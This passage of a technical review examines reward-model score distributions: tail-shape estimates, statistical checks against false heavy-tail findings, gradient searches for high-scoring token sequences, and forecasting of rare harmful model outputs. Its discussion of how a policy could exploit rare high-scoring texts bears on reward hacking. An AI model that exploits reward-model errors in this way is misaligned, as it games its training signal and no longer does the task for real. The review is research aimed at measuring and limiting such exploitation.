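Papers from 2025 and 2026 show score distributions for several newer reward models, usually to justify a method for choosing among responses. Most of these papers sample many responses to the same prompt, so the distributions aren't affected by differences in the zero point of scores between prompts.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026) report the most relevant measurements in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They started from two partial answers that a small Llama model had written to a competition mathematics problem, generated 5,000 completions of each, and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2. The bulk of each score distribution was irregular, but the logarithm of the density in the upper tail fell along a parabola, as it does for a normal distribution. An appendix has nine more examples.

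These plots are good evidence against a strong power law as far into the tail as they reach, but they distinguish less well between a normal tail and an exponential one. The top 5% of 5,000 scores contains 250 observations, so a threshold fit would estimate ξ with a standard error of about 0.06. The expected value of ξ is −0.12 for normal scores and 0 for exponential scores, a difference of only two standard errors.

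Other measurements show a left skew, meaning that scores trail off further below the mean than above it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) scored 8,192 responses per prompt from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Scores for the four prompts it shows in detail have skewness between −0.75 and −0.22, compared with zero for a normal distribution. *AdaBoN* (2025) found generally smooth distributions, with a strong left skew on the vast majority of prompts when the reward model ArmoRM scored a Qwen model's responses. A left skew is consistent with a light right tail but doesn't establish one, because the sample could miss a rare group of very high scores.

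*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) used a reward model from the Tülu 3 family to score 1,024 responses to each of nine grade-school mathematics problems. It reports two peaks in the scores and fits a mixture of two normal distributions to each problem's set. The same pattern appeared with two other reward models. If the fit is right, the tail is light, and the component with the larger standard deviation determines its far end.

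The paper suggests that the two peaks come from training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It attributes the normal shape of each peak to the central limit theorem, because a neural network adds up billions of terms. The second explanation seems a weak reason to expect light tails, because the normal approximation becomes accurate in the middle of a distribution long before it does in the extremes, and the terms inside a network are far from independent. Checking whether one peak consists of wrong answers requires tasks with known answers, such as those in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026).

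Scores are distributed differently on text that no language model wrote. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used several reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" All the distributions skewed right, and sampling can't explain this because the scoring was exhaustive. Starling's scores also skewed right on random tokens, but they skewed left on Llama outputs. A plausible reason is that most arbitrary strings are bad answers and a few happen to be good, while most of a chat model's answers are decent and a few fail.

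Some papers assume a tail shape without measuring it. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) takes the exponential of each score and fits an exponential distribution to the results above the median. Statements about the tail of these transformed scores do not carry over to the original scores. If the exponential fit were exact, the tail of the original scores would fall like exp(−c·exp(t)) for some positive c, much faster than a normal tail. If the original scores are normal instead, their exponentials are lognormal and therefore heavy-tailed.

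### The other meaning of "heavy" in Best-of-Tails

In Best-of-Tails, Hsu and colleagues estimate a tail parameter κ separately for each prompt and use it to decide how aggressively to select for high scores. They first scale the scores r to lie between 0 and 1. Their model for the gap between a score and the maximum is

P(1 − r ≤ g) ≈ g^(1/κ)

The reciprocal of the gap then follows a power law with exponent 1/κ, so Hill's formula can estimate κ. If this power law holds over the whole range, the share of responses within 0.1 of the maximum is one in ten billion at κ = 0.1, 10% at κ = 1, and 63% at κ = 5.

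Hsu and colleagues call the tail heavy when κ is large, meaning that many responses score close to the maximum. In extreme value theory, these tails have a finite endpoint and ξ = −κ. For example, scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have κ = 1 and ξ = −1. As κ shrinks toward zero, ξ rises toward zero, the value for normal and exponential tails. The tails they call light are therefore closest to a power law, although no positive κ gives one.

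The paper sometimes describes heavy tails as if the term had its usual meaning. It says they indicate "substantial headroom for exploration", but under its model the average gap to the maximum is 1/(1 + κ), which falls from 0.91 at κ = 0.1 to 0.17 at κ = 5. The headroom is therefore smallest when the tail is "heavy".

Hsu and colleagues plot estimates of κ for 500 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of instruction-following tasks, with 1,024 responses to each. They conclude from the wide variation in these estimates that no single selection rule suits every prompt. Some of this variation is noise. They compute each estimate from the top √N scores, which is 32 here, so the standard error is about 18% of κ. A prompt with a true κ of 0.1 could easily give an estimate between 0.07 and 0.13.

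Differences in average score may account for more of it. Suppose two prompts both have normal scores with the same standard deviation, but the maximum lies 6 standard deviations above the mean for one and 4 for the other. The top 32 of 1,024 scores would give a κ of about 0.10 for the first and 0.23 for the second, although the tails have the same shape. The estimate depends on how far the scores are from the maximum, just as the Hill estimator depends on how far they are from zero. It therefore also changes with the choice of maximum. For top scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 over a threshold of 0.80, the estimate is 0.79 if the maximum is 1 and 0.30 if it is 1.2.

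According to the paper, the estimate can have high variance with fewer than 50 responses, but according to an appendix, about 50 are enough to steer the method. With 50 responses, the rule uses the top seven, and the standard error is 38% of κ. But the method only uses κ to set a parameter between 1 (aggressive) and 2 (cautious). The formula is 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is usually the median estimate across prompts. For a typical prompt, an error of 38% moves this parameter from 1.50 to 1.38 or 1.58. That change is tolerable for choosing a response, even though κ is poorly measured.

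Hsu and colleagues also note that a distribution with several peaks can make their estimator's results misleading, which is a practical concern because *Sample, Don't Search* reports two peaks. Across mathematics, multiple-choice and instruction-following tasks, their adaptive rule generally avoided the late loss of quality seen with best-of-N, and it reached higher peak quality than an always-cautious rule. So κ seems useful for deciding how hard to select, but wide variation in κ is not evidence that some prompts have power-law tails.

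### Pooling prompts

Pooling one or a few responses from each of many prompts takes less compute than sampling many responses per prompt, but it can misrepresent the tail of the scores for a single prompt. In *BEACON* (2025), which used a Nemotron reward model, the scores for a single prompt were often roughly normal, with a mean and variance that differed from prompt to prompt. Some prompts had outliers, particularly very low scores.

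Normally distributed differences in prompt means do not by themselves give pooled scores heavy tails. If the prompt means and the scores around each mean are both normal with standard deviation 1, the pooled scores are normal with standard deviation 1.41.

Differences in spread between prompts are more dangerous because pooling the scores can produce a heavy tail even when no prompt has one. Suppose the scores for every prompt are normal with mean zero, and 5 divided by the prompt's variance follows a chi-squared distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. The middle 80% of prompts then have standard deviations between 0.74 and 1.76, a moderate range. But the pooled scores exactly follow Student's t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail with exponent 5 (ξ = 0.2). About one pooled score in 1,100 exceeds 6, compared with one in 90 million for a prompt with the median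 standard deviation of 1.07.

An analyst with only the pooled scores would correctly find a heavy tail but could wrongly conclude that a KL penalty can't control optimization. Reaching the far tail with little KL divergence would require shifting probability to the prompts with the widest score spreads, and a language model can't change the distribution of prompts.

For normal scores with standard deviation s, a KL divergence of d nats can raise the mean by at most s·√(2d). If the average divergence over all prompts is D, the optimizer gains most by spending more on prompts with larger variance, in proportion to s². The average score then rises by

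√(2D·(average of s²))

The average variance in this example is 5/3, so the largest possible gain is 1.8 points at a KL divergence of one nat and 0.18 points at 0.01 nats. The largest possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. If the pooled distribution belonged to a single prompt, the gain could be arbitrarily large at any KL divergence above zero.

Pooling is less of a problem when the pooled tail looks light. The pooled tail function is the average of the prompts' tail functions, so if it falls quickly, no large share of prompts can have a tail that falls slowly over the same range. This applies to the third sample of Kwa and colleagues, whose texts started from many different random openings and whose pooled scores were approximately normal. A heavy tail on one opening in 10,000 could still have gone undetected, because only one or two of the 16,000 texts would have come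 from such openings.

To study the shape of the tail within prompts, analysts can subtract each prompt's mean and divide by its standard deviation before pooling. This works only with many responses per prompt. In a sample of m scores, none can be more than (m − 1)/√m sample standard deviations above the mean, because an extreme score also inflates the standard deviation. With ten responses per prompt the limit is 2.85, so the pooled scores will look light-tailed even if the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed. With 1,024 responses the limit is 32, which is high enough for a heavy tail to be visible.

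## False heavy-tail findings in scores of language-model output

The papers cited for the last section's measurements mostly judged tails by looking at plots. Zhou instead fixed a set of formal checks in advance and found that several plausible results failed them. The scores came from a toxicity classifier and, separately, from a token-likelihood judge, which measures how improbable a text is under another language model. Neither is a reward model, so Zhou's values of ξ are not evidence about reward model errors. The method still applies to reward models, because a generalized Pareto fit needs only a list of scores, and the same mistakes are possible with any list.

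Zhou asked whether two language models with the same average toxicity, and the same average toxicity among their worst outputs, can still differ in ξ. Four open models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo) each generated one completion for each of 30,000 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. The Detoxify classifier assigned each completion a probability of being toxic.

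### The five checks

A pair of models is eligible for comparison only if it meets five conditions:

- The 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean score lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10.
- The interval for the difference in tail average (the mean of the top 10% of scores) lies entirely between −0.20 and 0.20.
- Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
- Each model's exceedances pass the Anderson–Darling test at the 5% level.
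- Each model's estimate of ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentiles up or down.

To pass, an eligible pair must have 95% confidence intervals for the two values of ξ that do not overlap, and estimates that differ by more than 0.10.

The conditions on means and tail averages are equivalence tests, because an ordinary significance test would pass almost any pair when the sample is small and reject pairs over trivial differences when it is large. The tolerances are in logits (log odds). At a typical score of 0.003, an increase of 0.10 logits raises the probability only to 0.0033.

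### How many exceedances a comparison needs

A fitted ξ has a standard error of (1 + ξ)/√m with m exceedances. If two independent samples have the same m and similar ξ, the standard error of the difference between their estimates is

s = (1 + ξ)·√(2/m)

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the estimates are more than 1.96·s apart. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference Δ has to be larger than 1.96·s by a further 0.84·s. Setting Δ = 2.80·s and solving for m gives

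m = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·(1 + ξ)²/Δ² ≈ 15.7·(1 + ξ)²/Δ²

Zhou tabulates the result for ξ near zero.

| True difference in ξ | Exceedances per model | Prompts per model, threshold at the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

The 30,000 prompts give 1,500 exceedances, slightly too few to detect a difference of 0.10 in ξ. Detecting the same difference takes more data when the tails are heavier, about 2,800 exceedances per model if both values of ξ are near 0.33.

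These numbers are minimums, because requiring non-overlapping intervals is stricter than the test in the derivation. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the estimates differ by 2.77·s, while the test requires a difference of 1.96·s. Replacing 1.96 with 2.77 in the formula raises the requirement for a difference of 0.10 from 1,570 to about 2,600.

Zhou also tested the two pass criteria on synthetic data, drawing 80 pairs of samples per setting from generalized Pareto distributions with known ξ. When there was no true difference in ξ, at most 4% of pairs passed at any sample size between 200 and 3,000. With a difference of 0.05, at most 9% passed. With a difference of 0.15, the pass rate was 79% at 1,000 exceedances and 90% at 1,500. With a difference of 0.20, it rose from 61% at 500 exceedances to 94% at 1,000.

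When the true difference was exactly 0.10, the pass rate leveled off near 46%. More data would not help much, because about half of all estimates fall below 0.10 when the true value is 0.10. The simulation varied the number of exceedances but did not test the other four eligibility checks. Zhou drew every sample from the generalized Pareto distribution, generated no scores below the threshold, and did not scan across thresholds.

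### A difference that disappeared with more data

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to Qwen's input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. With 100 exceedances per condition, the estimate of ξ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with a moderate amount. This difference of 0.28 is almost three times the required minimum, and the Anderson–Darling test did not reject the fit in any condition, with p-values of 0.61 or more. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

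The minimum of 500 exceedances excludes the pilot result, but a standard error would have been enough to discount it. With 100 exceedances and ξ around 0.8, the standard error of the difference, s, is about 0.26, so the two estimates differed by 1.1 standard errors. Their confidence intervals, 0.24 to 1.00 and 0.65 to 1.33, also overlap widely. This mistake is mainly a risk for analysts who report ξ without an interval.

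### Scores between 0 and 1

The full-size estimates were stable but badly misleading. On the probability scale, all four models appeared to have extremely heavy tails. Zhou then converted each probability p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), and the heavy tails disappeared.

| Model | ξ from probabilities, top 5% | Anderson–Darling p | ξ from logits, top 1% | Anderson–Darling p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.080 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
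| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | 0.020 | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.004 | −0.10 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | 0.002 | −0.18 | 0.25 |

A score that can't exceed 1 can't have a power-law tail, so the estimates in the first column must be wrong about the far tail. The Anderson–Darling test rejected three of the four fits but not Qwen's, even though the same bound rules out its estimate of 0.91.

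A short calculation shows where such readings can come from. Suppose the logits have an exponential tail with scale 1, which is light. Converting them to probabilities gives

P(p > x) ∝ (1 − x)/x

When x is small, this is close to 1/x, a power law with ξ = 1. When x is close to 1, it is close to 1 − x, the tail of a uniform distribution, which has ξ = −1. The same light-tailed logits can therefore give a fitted ξ near 1 or near −1, depending on the threshold. Mistral-Nemo's probabilities, for example, gave estimates of 1.21 at the top 5% and −1.01 at the top 1%, where 14% of the exceedances were above 0.9.

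Zhou attributes both readings to the upper bound, and argues that when a fixed share of scores sits exactly at the maximum, the fitted ξ approaches −1 as the threshold approaches that maximum. This explains the reading of −1.01 but not the positive readings, which more likely come from the low end of the scale, where a probability is almost exactly the exponential of its logit. If so, exponentiating reward scores, as *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* does, would be enough to produce a false heavy tail, even if the scores had no upper bound.

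ξ always depends on the scale, although Zhou calls the logit result the true tail shape. For a reward model, the relevant scale is the one the optimizer uses. Raw reward scores are already on a logit scale, since the Bradley–Terry model treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds of a preference. Dividing them by a constant leaves ξ unchanged, but passing them through a sigmoid (the function that turns logits into probabilities) changes it. Clipping puts many scores exactly at the cap, so a ξ near −1 measured after clipping would mostly reflect the cap.

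Gui and colleagues avoid choosing a scale by using ranks. Their statistic is the average true value of the top-ranked responses minus the average over all responses, and no increasing transformation of the scores changes it. Unlike ξ, it requires known true values.

The token-likelihood judge has no upper bound, but the Anderson–Darling test also rejected the generalized Pareto distribution for its scores, for every model and at all three thresholds Zhou tried. Without that test, Mistral-Nemo's estimate of 0.13, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.18, would have looked like a modest power law. The highest scores belonged to several unrelated kinds of text, including stray end markers, JavaScript boilerplate and oddly worded instructions, and one smooth curve can't be expected to fit such a mixture. Reward scores could easily have the same problem, because their extremes may also come from several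 kinds of unusual text.

### One threshold out of five

After switching to logits, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At the 97th percentile, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B met both pass criteria, with a difference of 0.139, and every condition except stability. No pair did so at any other threshold.

This result failed the stability check because Qwen's estimate of ξ changed too much between neighboring thresholds. The estimate was 0.008 at the 97th percentile and −0.004 at the 99th, a change of only 0.012, so the estimate at the 95th percentile must have caused the failure.

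This is the least clear-cut of the three false positives. With 900 exceedances per model, the difference of 0.139 is about three standard errors. That would be unusual for a single comparison, but it is less unusual for the largest of 30 overlapping comparisons. The same two models still differed by 0.095 at the 99th percentile.

The better objection is that neither model has a single ξ to compare. Across thresholds from the 70th to the 98.5th percentile, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.19, depending on the model. Sampling error at those thresholds is only about 0.01 to 0.05, so most of the variation must be a real change in shape between the body of the distribution and its tail, rather than noise, as Zhou calls it. A difference between the models at one threshold may then show only that their distributions change shape at different points.

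### Limits of the negative result

Zhou concludes that ξ does not distinguish the four models. This conclusion rests on one pair, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, because no other two models were close enough in both mean and tail average to be compared. Halving the tolerances leaves no eligible pair. Doubling them gives three, and the two models in each pair differ in ξ by at most 0.10.

Zhou also chose the threshold for the final comparison after seeing the data. The plan was to compare probabilities at the 95th percentile, but the published comparison uses logits at the 99th, the only threshold at which all four models passed the Anderson–Darling test. The published plan already lists tolerances in logits, so it is unclear when Zhou set the tolerances. Zhou discloses the change of threshold and reports that no pair passes every check at any of the five thresholds.

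But the final comparison doesn't meet Zhou's own conditions. The top 1% of 30,000 scores contains 300 exceedances, fewer than the required 500. The stability check can't be run either, because raising the threshold by two percentiles would take it past the 100th. With 300 exceedances per model, an ordinary test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it is at least about 0.22, so the result is weak evidence that the two tails have the same shape. Zhou is suitably cautious, saying only that the study found no difference above the minimum.

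All the data come from one set of prompts, with one completion per prompt, so the estimates describe pooled tails and may partly reflect differences between prompts. No finding on real data has ever passed the full set of checks. Nobody knows whether a genuine difference would pass, or whether an analyst could reach a false one by changing the scale and threshold for reasons that each seem sound. Zhou reports that those changes made a positive result less likely in this study.

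### The checks applied to reward models

The conditions on means and tail averages apply only to comparisons. For the tail of a single reward model, the relevant checks are the number of exceedances, the fit and the stability. The table applies these checks to published measurements, with the threshold at the top 5%. "Undecided" means the paper doesn't report the necessary calculation.

| Measurement | Exceedances | At least 500? | Fit | Stability |
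|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, Pythia, random tokens | 1,500 | pass | undecided | undecided |
| Kwa and colleagues, Starling, random tokens | 1,500 | pass | undecided | undecided |
| Kwa and colleagues, Starling, Llama outputs | 800 | pass | undecided | undecided |
| Li and colleagues, one partial answer | 250 | fail | undecided | undecided |
| Hsu and colleagues, one prompt | 51 | fail | undecided | undecided |
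| *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, one problem | 500 | pass | undecided | undecided |

Kwa and colleagues have enough data, and they avoid the distortion from the probability scale by using raw reward scores. Their unstable Hill plots don't show whether their result passes the stability check, because a generalized Pareto estimate can be stable when a Hill plot is not.

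If the scores still exist, the fit and stability checks would take little work. The two Starling samples are also large enough to detect a difference in ξ of about 0.12 between random tokens and model outputs, but that comparison would first have to pass the equivalence checks, which seems unlikely for two such different kinds of text.

Hsu and colleagues use even fewer scores than the table suggests, only the top 32 of 1,024. The minimum of 500 is somewhat unfair to them because it suits the generalized Pareto fit, and Hill's formula has a much smaller standard error when its assumptions hold. When their tail parameter κ is around 0.15, about 35 scores per prompt would then be enough to detect a difference of 0.10. The weakness is that they don't test those assumptions. They also don't match prompts on average score before comparing them, which the equivalence check on means would require.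 They generated 12,600 responses for each AlpacaFarm prompt, so they could use 630 exceedances per prompt and run every check.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* uses 10,000 answers per problem, so the top 5% of scores gives exactly 500 exceedances, but only if correct and incorrect answers are pooled. If the language model solves a problem 5% of the time, the top 5% of correct answers contains just 25. The paper's Anderson–Darling tests cover whole distributions, so they don't show whether the exceedances follow a generalized Pareto distribution. A comparison of correct with incorrect answers would usually fail the equivalence check on means, because a useful reward model gives correct answers higher scores. This isn't a flaw in the paper, which doesn't claim that ξ adds information beyond the mean.

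Zhou's criteria guard against false claims that two tails differ. Kwa and colleagues make the opposite kind of claim, that a tail is light, but failing to find a positive ξ doesn't establish that. The reasoning behind the equivalence tests suggests requiring the whole confidence interval for ξ to lie below a limit chosen in advance. If Starling's scores on Llama outputs are as close to normal as they look, the top 800 should give a ξ of about −0.12, with an interval from −0.18 to −0.06. That interval would meet a limit of zero, though only for the part of the tail that a sample of 16,000 texts covers.

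## Searching and extrapolating beyond the sample

Starling's scores on Llama outputs look light-tailed, but only over the range the sample covers. To study the tail beyond that range, researchers have searched directly for high scores, scored every text in a small set, and extrapolated from samples.

### A directed search on Starling

Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. Their coordinate search starts from a sequence and repeatedly swaps individual tokens, using the reward model's gradients to pick promising swaps. Running it for 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens took about eight hours on one GPU.

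The best sequence scored 2.24. Its log-probability under Llama 2 7B-chat was −1,339.7, or about −10.1 per token. A token picked uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000 has a log-probability of −10.4, so Llama was only slightly more likely, per token, to generate this sequence than uniform random sampling was.

Suppose a policy behaves like Llama but outputs this sequence a fraction α of the time. If q is the sequence's probability under Llama, the KL divergence is about α·ln(α/q). For α = 0.01 this is

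0.01·(−4.6 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats

The mean score rises by 1% of the gap between the sequence's score and Llama's mean score. Kwa and colleagues write the gap as 2.2377 − 0.3329 and the gain as 0.02571, but that gap would give a gain of only 0.019. The printed gain requires a mean score of −0.3329 rather than +0.3329, which makes the gap 2.5706. (Their KL expression has a sign error too. It subtracts 1,339.7 instead of adding it, which would make the divergence negative.)

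With the signs corrected, the policy gains 0.026 points at a divergence of 13.35 nats, or about 520 nats per point. If scores were normal, the same divergence could raise the mean by 5.2 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues also note that selecting high-scoring responses would gain far more.

The figure of 520 nats per point applies only to one particular text. Many other texts may score above 2.24, and their combined probability may be far larger. The search proves only that P(U ≥ 2.24) is at least exp(−1,340), a bound too small to be useful. A search can only bound a tail from below, although the paper's abstract presents it as a way to measure tails.

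### Failed searches and isolated extremes

A search that finds no extreme scores is weak evidence of a light tail, partly because it tests so few of the possible sequences. There are about 10⁵⁹⁹ sequences of 133 tokens, and a coordinate search tests only those it can reach through a series of promising token swaps. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their search can't rule out a heavy tail.

A search can also miss texts that are much more probable than the ones it finds. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy, because the hash behaves like a random number.

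Suppose a reward model gave an enormous score to every text with one particular 256-bit hash. Among long and varied responses, such texts would have a combined probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ (a log-probability of −177), so no practical search would find one. Yet they would be vastly more probable than the sequence found for Starling, and a policy could produce them in 1% of its responses with a KL divergence of 1.7 nats.

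A failed search is some evidence about what training will exploit, because training may also fail to find the texts that the search missed, in which case they would do no harm. This evidence is limited because RLHF samples fluent responses from a language model, while the search on Starling moved through sequences that Llama would almost never write, so either method could miss what the other finds.

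A high score found by search is also hard to interpret without the text's probability. If the best sequence had scored 1,000 at the same log-probability, using it 1% of the time would have gained about 10 points for 13.35 nats. An exponential tail of scale 1 requires slightly fewer nats per point, so even a score of 1,000 would have been compatible with a light tail. A text only 20 points above the mean, but with a probability of one in a million, would be a worse sign, because using it 1% of the time would gain 0.2 points for about 0.09 nats, roughly a third as many nats per point as the 1,000-point sequence.

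Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. An optimizer searching for bad behavior can find cases too rare to matter, and it can miss common ones by searching the wrong kind of input or getting stuck.

### Scoring every one-token answer

Researchers who score every text in a set find all its high scores, so they don't need to estimate the tail. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* did this for one-token answers to the "greatest thing ever" question. It tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard. The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2.

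All ten score distributions were skewed right, from slightly (skewness 0.07) to strongly (1.76). The smallest model, based on Gemma, gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE" and its lowest scores, around −9.6, mainly to slurs and words for violence. A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36, and ".assertFalse", a fragment of program code, lowest, at −11.43.

The top scores were 7.0 standard deviations above the mean for the Gemma-based model and 6.3 for the Llama-based one. These figures are approximate because the study computed means and variances only on tokens that all the models share. The highest of 256,000 normal draws would be about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 256,000 exponential draws about 12. The upper tail therefore reaches further than a normal tail but not as far as an exponential one.

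A complete list of scores also gives the exact limits of optimization. If the reference distribution picks tokens uniformly, a policy that always answers "LOVE" has a KL divergence of 12.5 nats and gains 9.8 points on the Gemma-based model, the most that any policy restricted to one token can gain.

However, the uniform distribution is a poor approximation of a language model's output. The study also found that "Love" was the most likely token in answer to the same question for four of the five instruction-tuned Gemma models. An answer that takes many nats to reach from the uniform distribution may therefore take almost none to reach from a language model. Weighting each token's score by the language model's probability for that token would give the relevant distribution exactly. The study only compares the two rankings informally and leaves a fuller analysis to later work.

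Answer length is the more serious limit. The Gemma vocabulary allows 66 billion two-token answers, which would take 76 days to score at 10,000 per second. Three-token answers would take about 53,000 years. Even scoring one-token answers takes enough computation that *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the data, limits its own scoring to selected nouns.

A coordinate search on the Gemma-based model found a three-token answer that scored 9.4, more than twice the one-token maximum. The answer was the word "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a period after it. For a similar question without the one-word limit, a search found a much longer answer that scored 9.7. Both searches may have missed higher-scoring answers, so the small difference between these scores doesn't establish that scores level off with length.

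A complete list of scores also gives only U, not the error X. The study compared the models' scores for more than 7,000 things and concepts with rankings by users of a website. Agreement was moderate, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.29. One model put "Sports bra" first, which looks like a large positive error at the top of the distribution.

### Choosing a tail shape

When there are too many texts to score them all, an analyst can fit a curve to the highest sampled scores and extend it. The result depends heavily on the curve, even if the analyst knows exactly which scores 1% and 0.1% of texts exceed and wants to estimate the score that one text in 100,000 exceeds.

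| True distribution | Forecast from a normal tail | Forecast from an exponential tail | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Exponential, scale 1 | 10.4 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Standard lognormal | 40 | 45 | 71 |
| Power law, exponent 3 | 18 | 21 | 46 |

Both forecasts are much too low when the true tail is heavy, even though there is no sampling noise. Extrapolating from a light-tailed curve is therefore a poor way to tell whether a tail is heavy. It can still be accurate for reward models whose tails are light, but the only way to check its accuracy is to draw the larger sample.

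### Forecasting best-of-N scores

Developers who plan to use best-of-N might want to train a language model for its best-of-N score instead of its average score. Doing this directly requires at least N responses per prompt during training, which takes a lot of compute. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, propose generating a smaller number of responses, m, and extrapolating to N. They justify assuming a normal tail with their earlier measurements on Skywork-Reward-V2 and other reward models.

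Their method assumes that the upper part of each prompt's score distribution is exactly normal. At their usual setting, this means the whole upper half. The expected best-of-N score is then very nearly

μ + c·σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the top quarter of scores, and c depends only on N. By their formula, c is 2.69 for N = 128 and 3.61 for N = 512. With m = 64, an estimate of μ and σ uses just 16 scores.

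The paper proves that the bias in the resulting training signal is at most a constant times √(ln N)/m, and that the bias of a corrected version shrinks faster as m grows. These bounds cover the error from having few responses, but not the error from assuming the wrong tail shape. If scores followed the power law with exponent 3, the formula would forecast 7.3 for best-of-512 even with perfect values of μ and σ, while the true value would be 10.8.

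The language-model experiments report the trained models' scores but not the accuracy of the forecasts, though the published scores allow a simple check. If scores are normally distributed, the expected best of N is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean at N = 16, 2.34 at N = 64 and 3.04 at N = 512. A small Llama model trained with GRPO, a standard method that targets the average score, had an average best-of-N score of 8.40 at N = 16 and 11.03 at N = 64 over 250 prompts. The table extrapolates from these two scores to N = 512, assuming either a normal or an exponential tail, and does the same for a model trained with the new method.

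| Training method | Normal forecast | Exponential forecast | Measured best-of-512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 14.23 | 15.04 | 14.20 |
| Tail extrapolation | 15.82 | 16.65 | 15.71 |

The normal forecasts are off by 0.03 and 0.11, about what sampling error would produce, while the exponential forecasts are off by more than 0.8. This is good evidence that Skywork-Reward-V2's scores on these responses have a roughly normal tail down to about the top one in 500. Because the scores are averages over prompts, a heavy tail on a few prompts could still go unnoticed.

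Tail extrapolation clearly helped as a training method. It raised the best-of-512 score over GRPO's by 1.52 points with m = 64 and by 0.87 points with m = 16. These runs used the formula's default target of N = 128, so they did not depend on forecasting all the way to 512. Raising the target to 256 reduced the gain at best-of-512 to 0.84 points, and raising it to 512 reduced the gain to 0.46. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the noise in estimating a more extreme score from the same few responses. They advise tuning the target N rather than setting it to the N that developers will use.

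### Forecasting rare behaviors

Jones and colleagues extrapolate much further. They wanted to predict whether a language model that behaves well on a few hundred test queries will misbehave on some query among tens of thousands. For each query they measured p, the probability that the model's output shows the bad behavior, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They then converted p to a score:

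ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The extrapolation assumes an exponential tail, so it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the fraction of queries with scores above ψ, using the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory doesn't guarantee a straight line even when ξ = 0, because the scale of the exceedances can keep changing as the threshold rises.

The main tests used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the ψ scores. About 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude. Given the average of 1.7, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts come without uncertainty estimates, so a user can't tell from a forecast alone whether it is one of the bad ones.

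The forecast of how many queries exceed a fixed p is the more relevant test for reward models, since it corresponds to P(U > t). The average error was 0.84 orders of magnitude with 100 queries and 0.76 with 1,000, or a factor of about six or seven. The normal fit was off by a factor of several thousand. More queries helped little, perhaps because the line is always fitted to ten scores. Even if the tail really is exponential, ten exceedances determine its scale only to within about 32%.

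The forecasts of the highest p were too low only 34% of the time, so most errors were on the safe side. This may not hold for reward scores. A straight line overestimates the extremes of a normal tail but underestimates those of a heavy tail, and underestimates matter most for reward models with heavy tails.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Search and probability estimation can also work together. In importance sampling, an analyst draws texts from a distribution q that makes the rare event common, then corrects for having done so. If p is the original distribution, then

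P(U > t) = average, over texts x drawn from q, of p(x)/q(x) if U(x) > t and zero otherwise

This requires no assumption about the shape of the tail. Wu and Hilton tested the idea on a different rare event, in which a small transformer assigns the highest next-token probability to one particular token. They used models with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial sources of text. The target tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples per source and model. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

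One of Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods draws texts with probability proportional to p(x)·exp(s(x)/T), where s is the model's score for the target token and T sets how strongly the method favors high scores. They note that this distribution maximizes the average of s minus T times the KL divergence from p. If s were a reward score, the distribution would be the optimal policy in RLHF with a KL penalty of weight T. Researchers could then use the same draws to estimate how rare high scores are and to see what a fully optimized policy would write.

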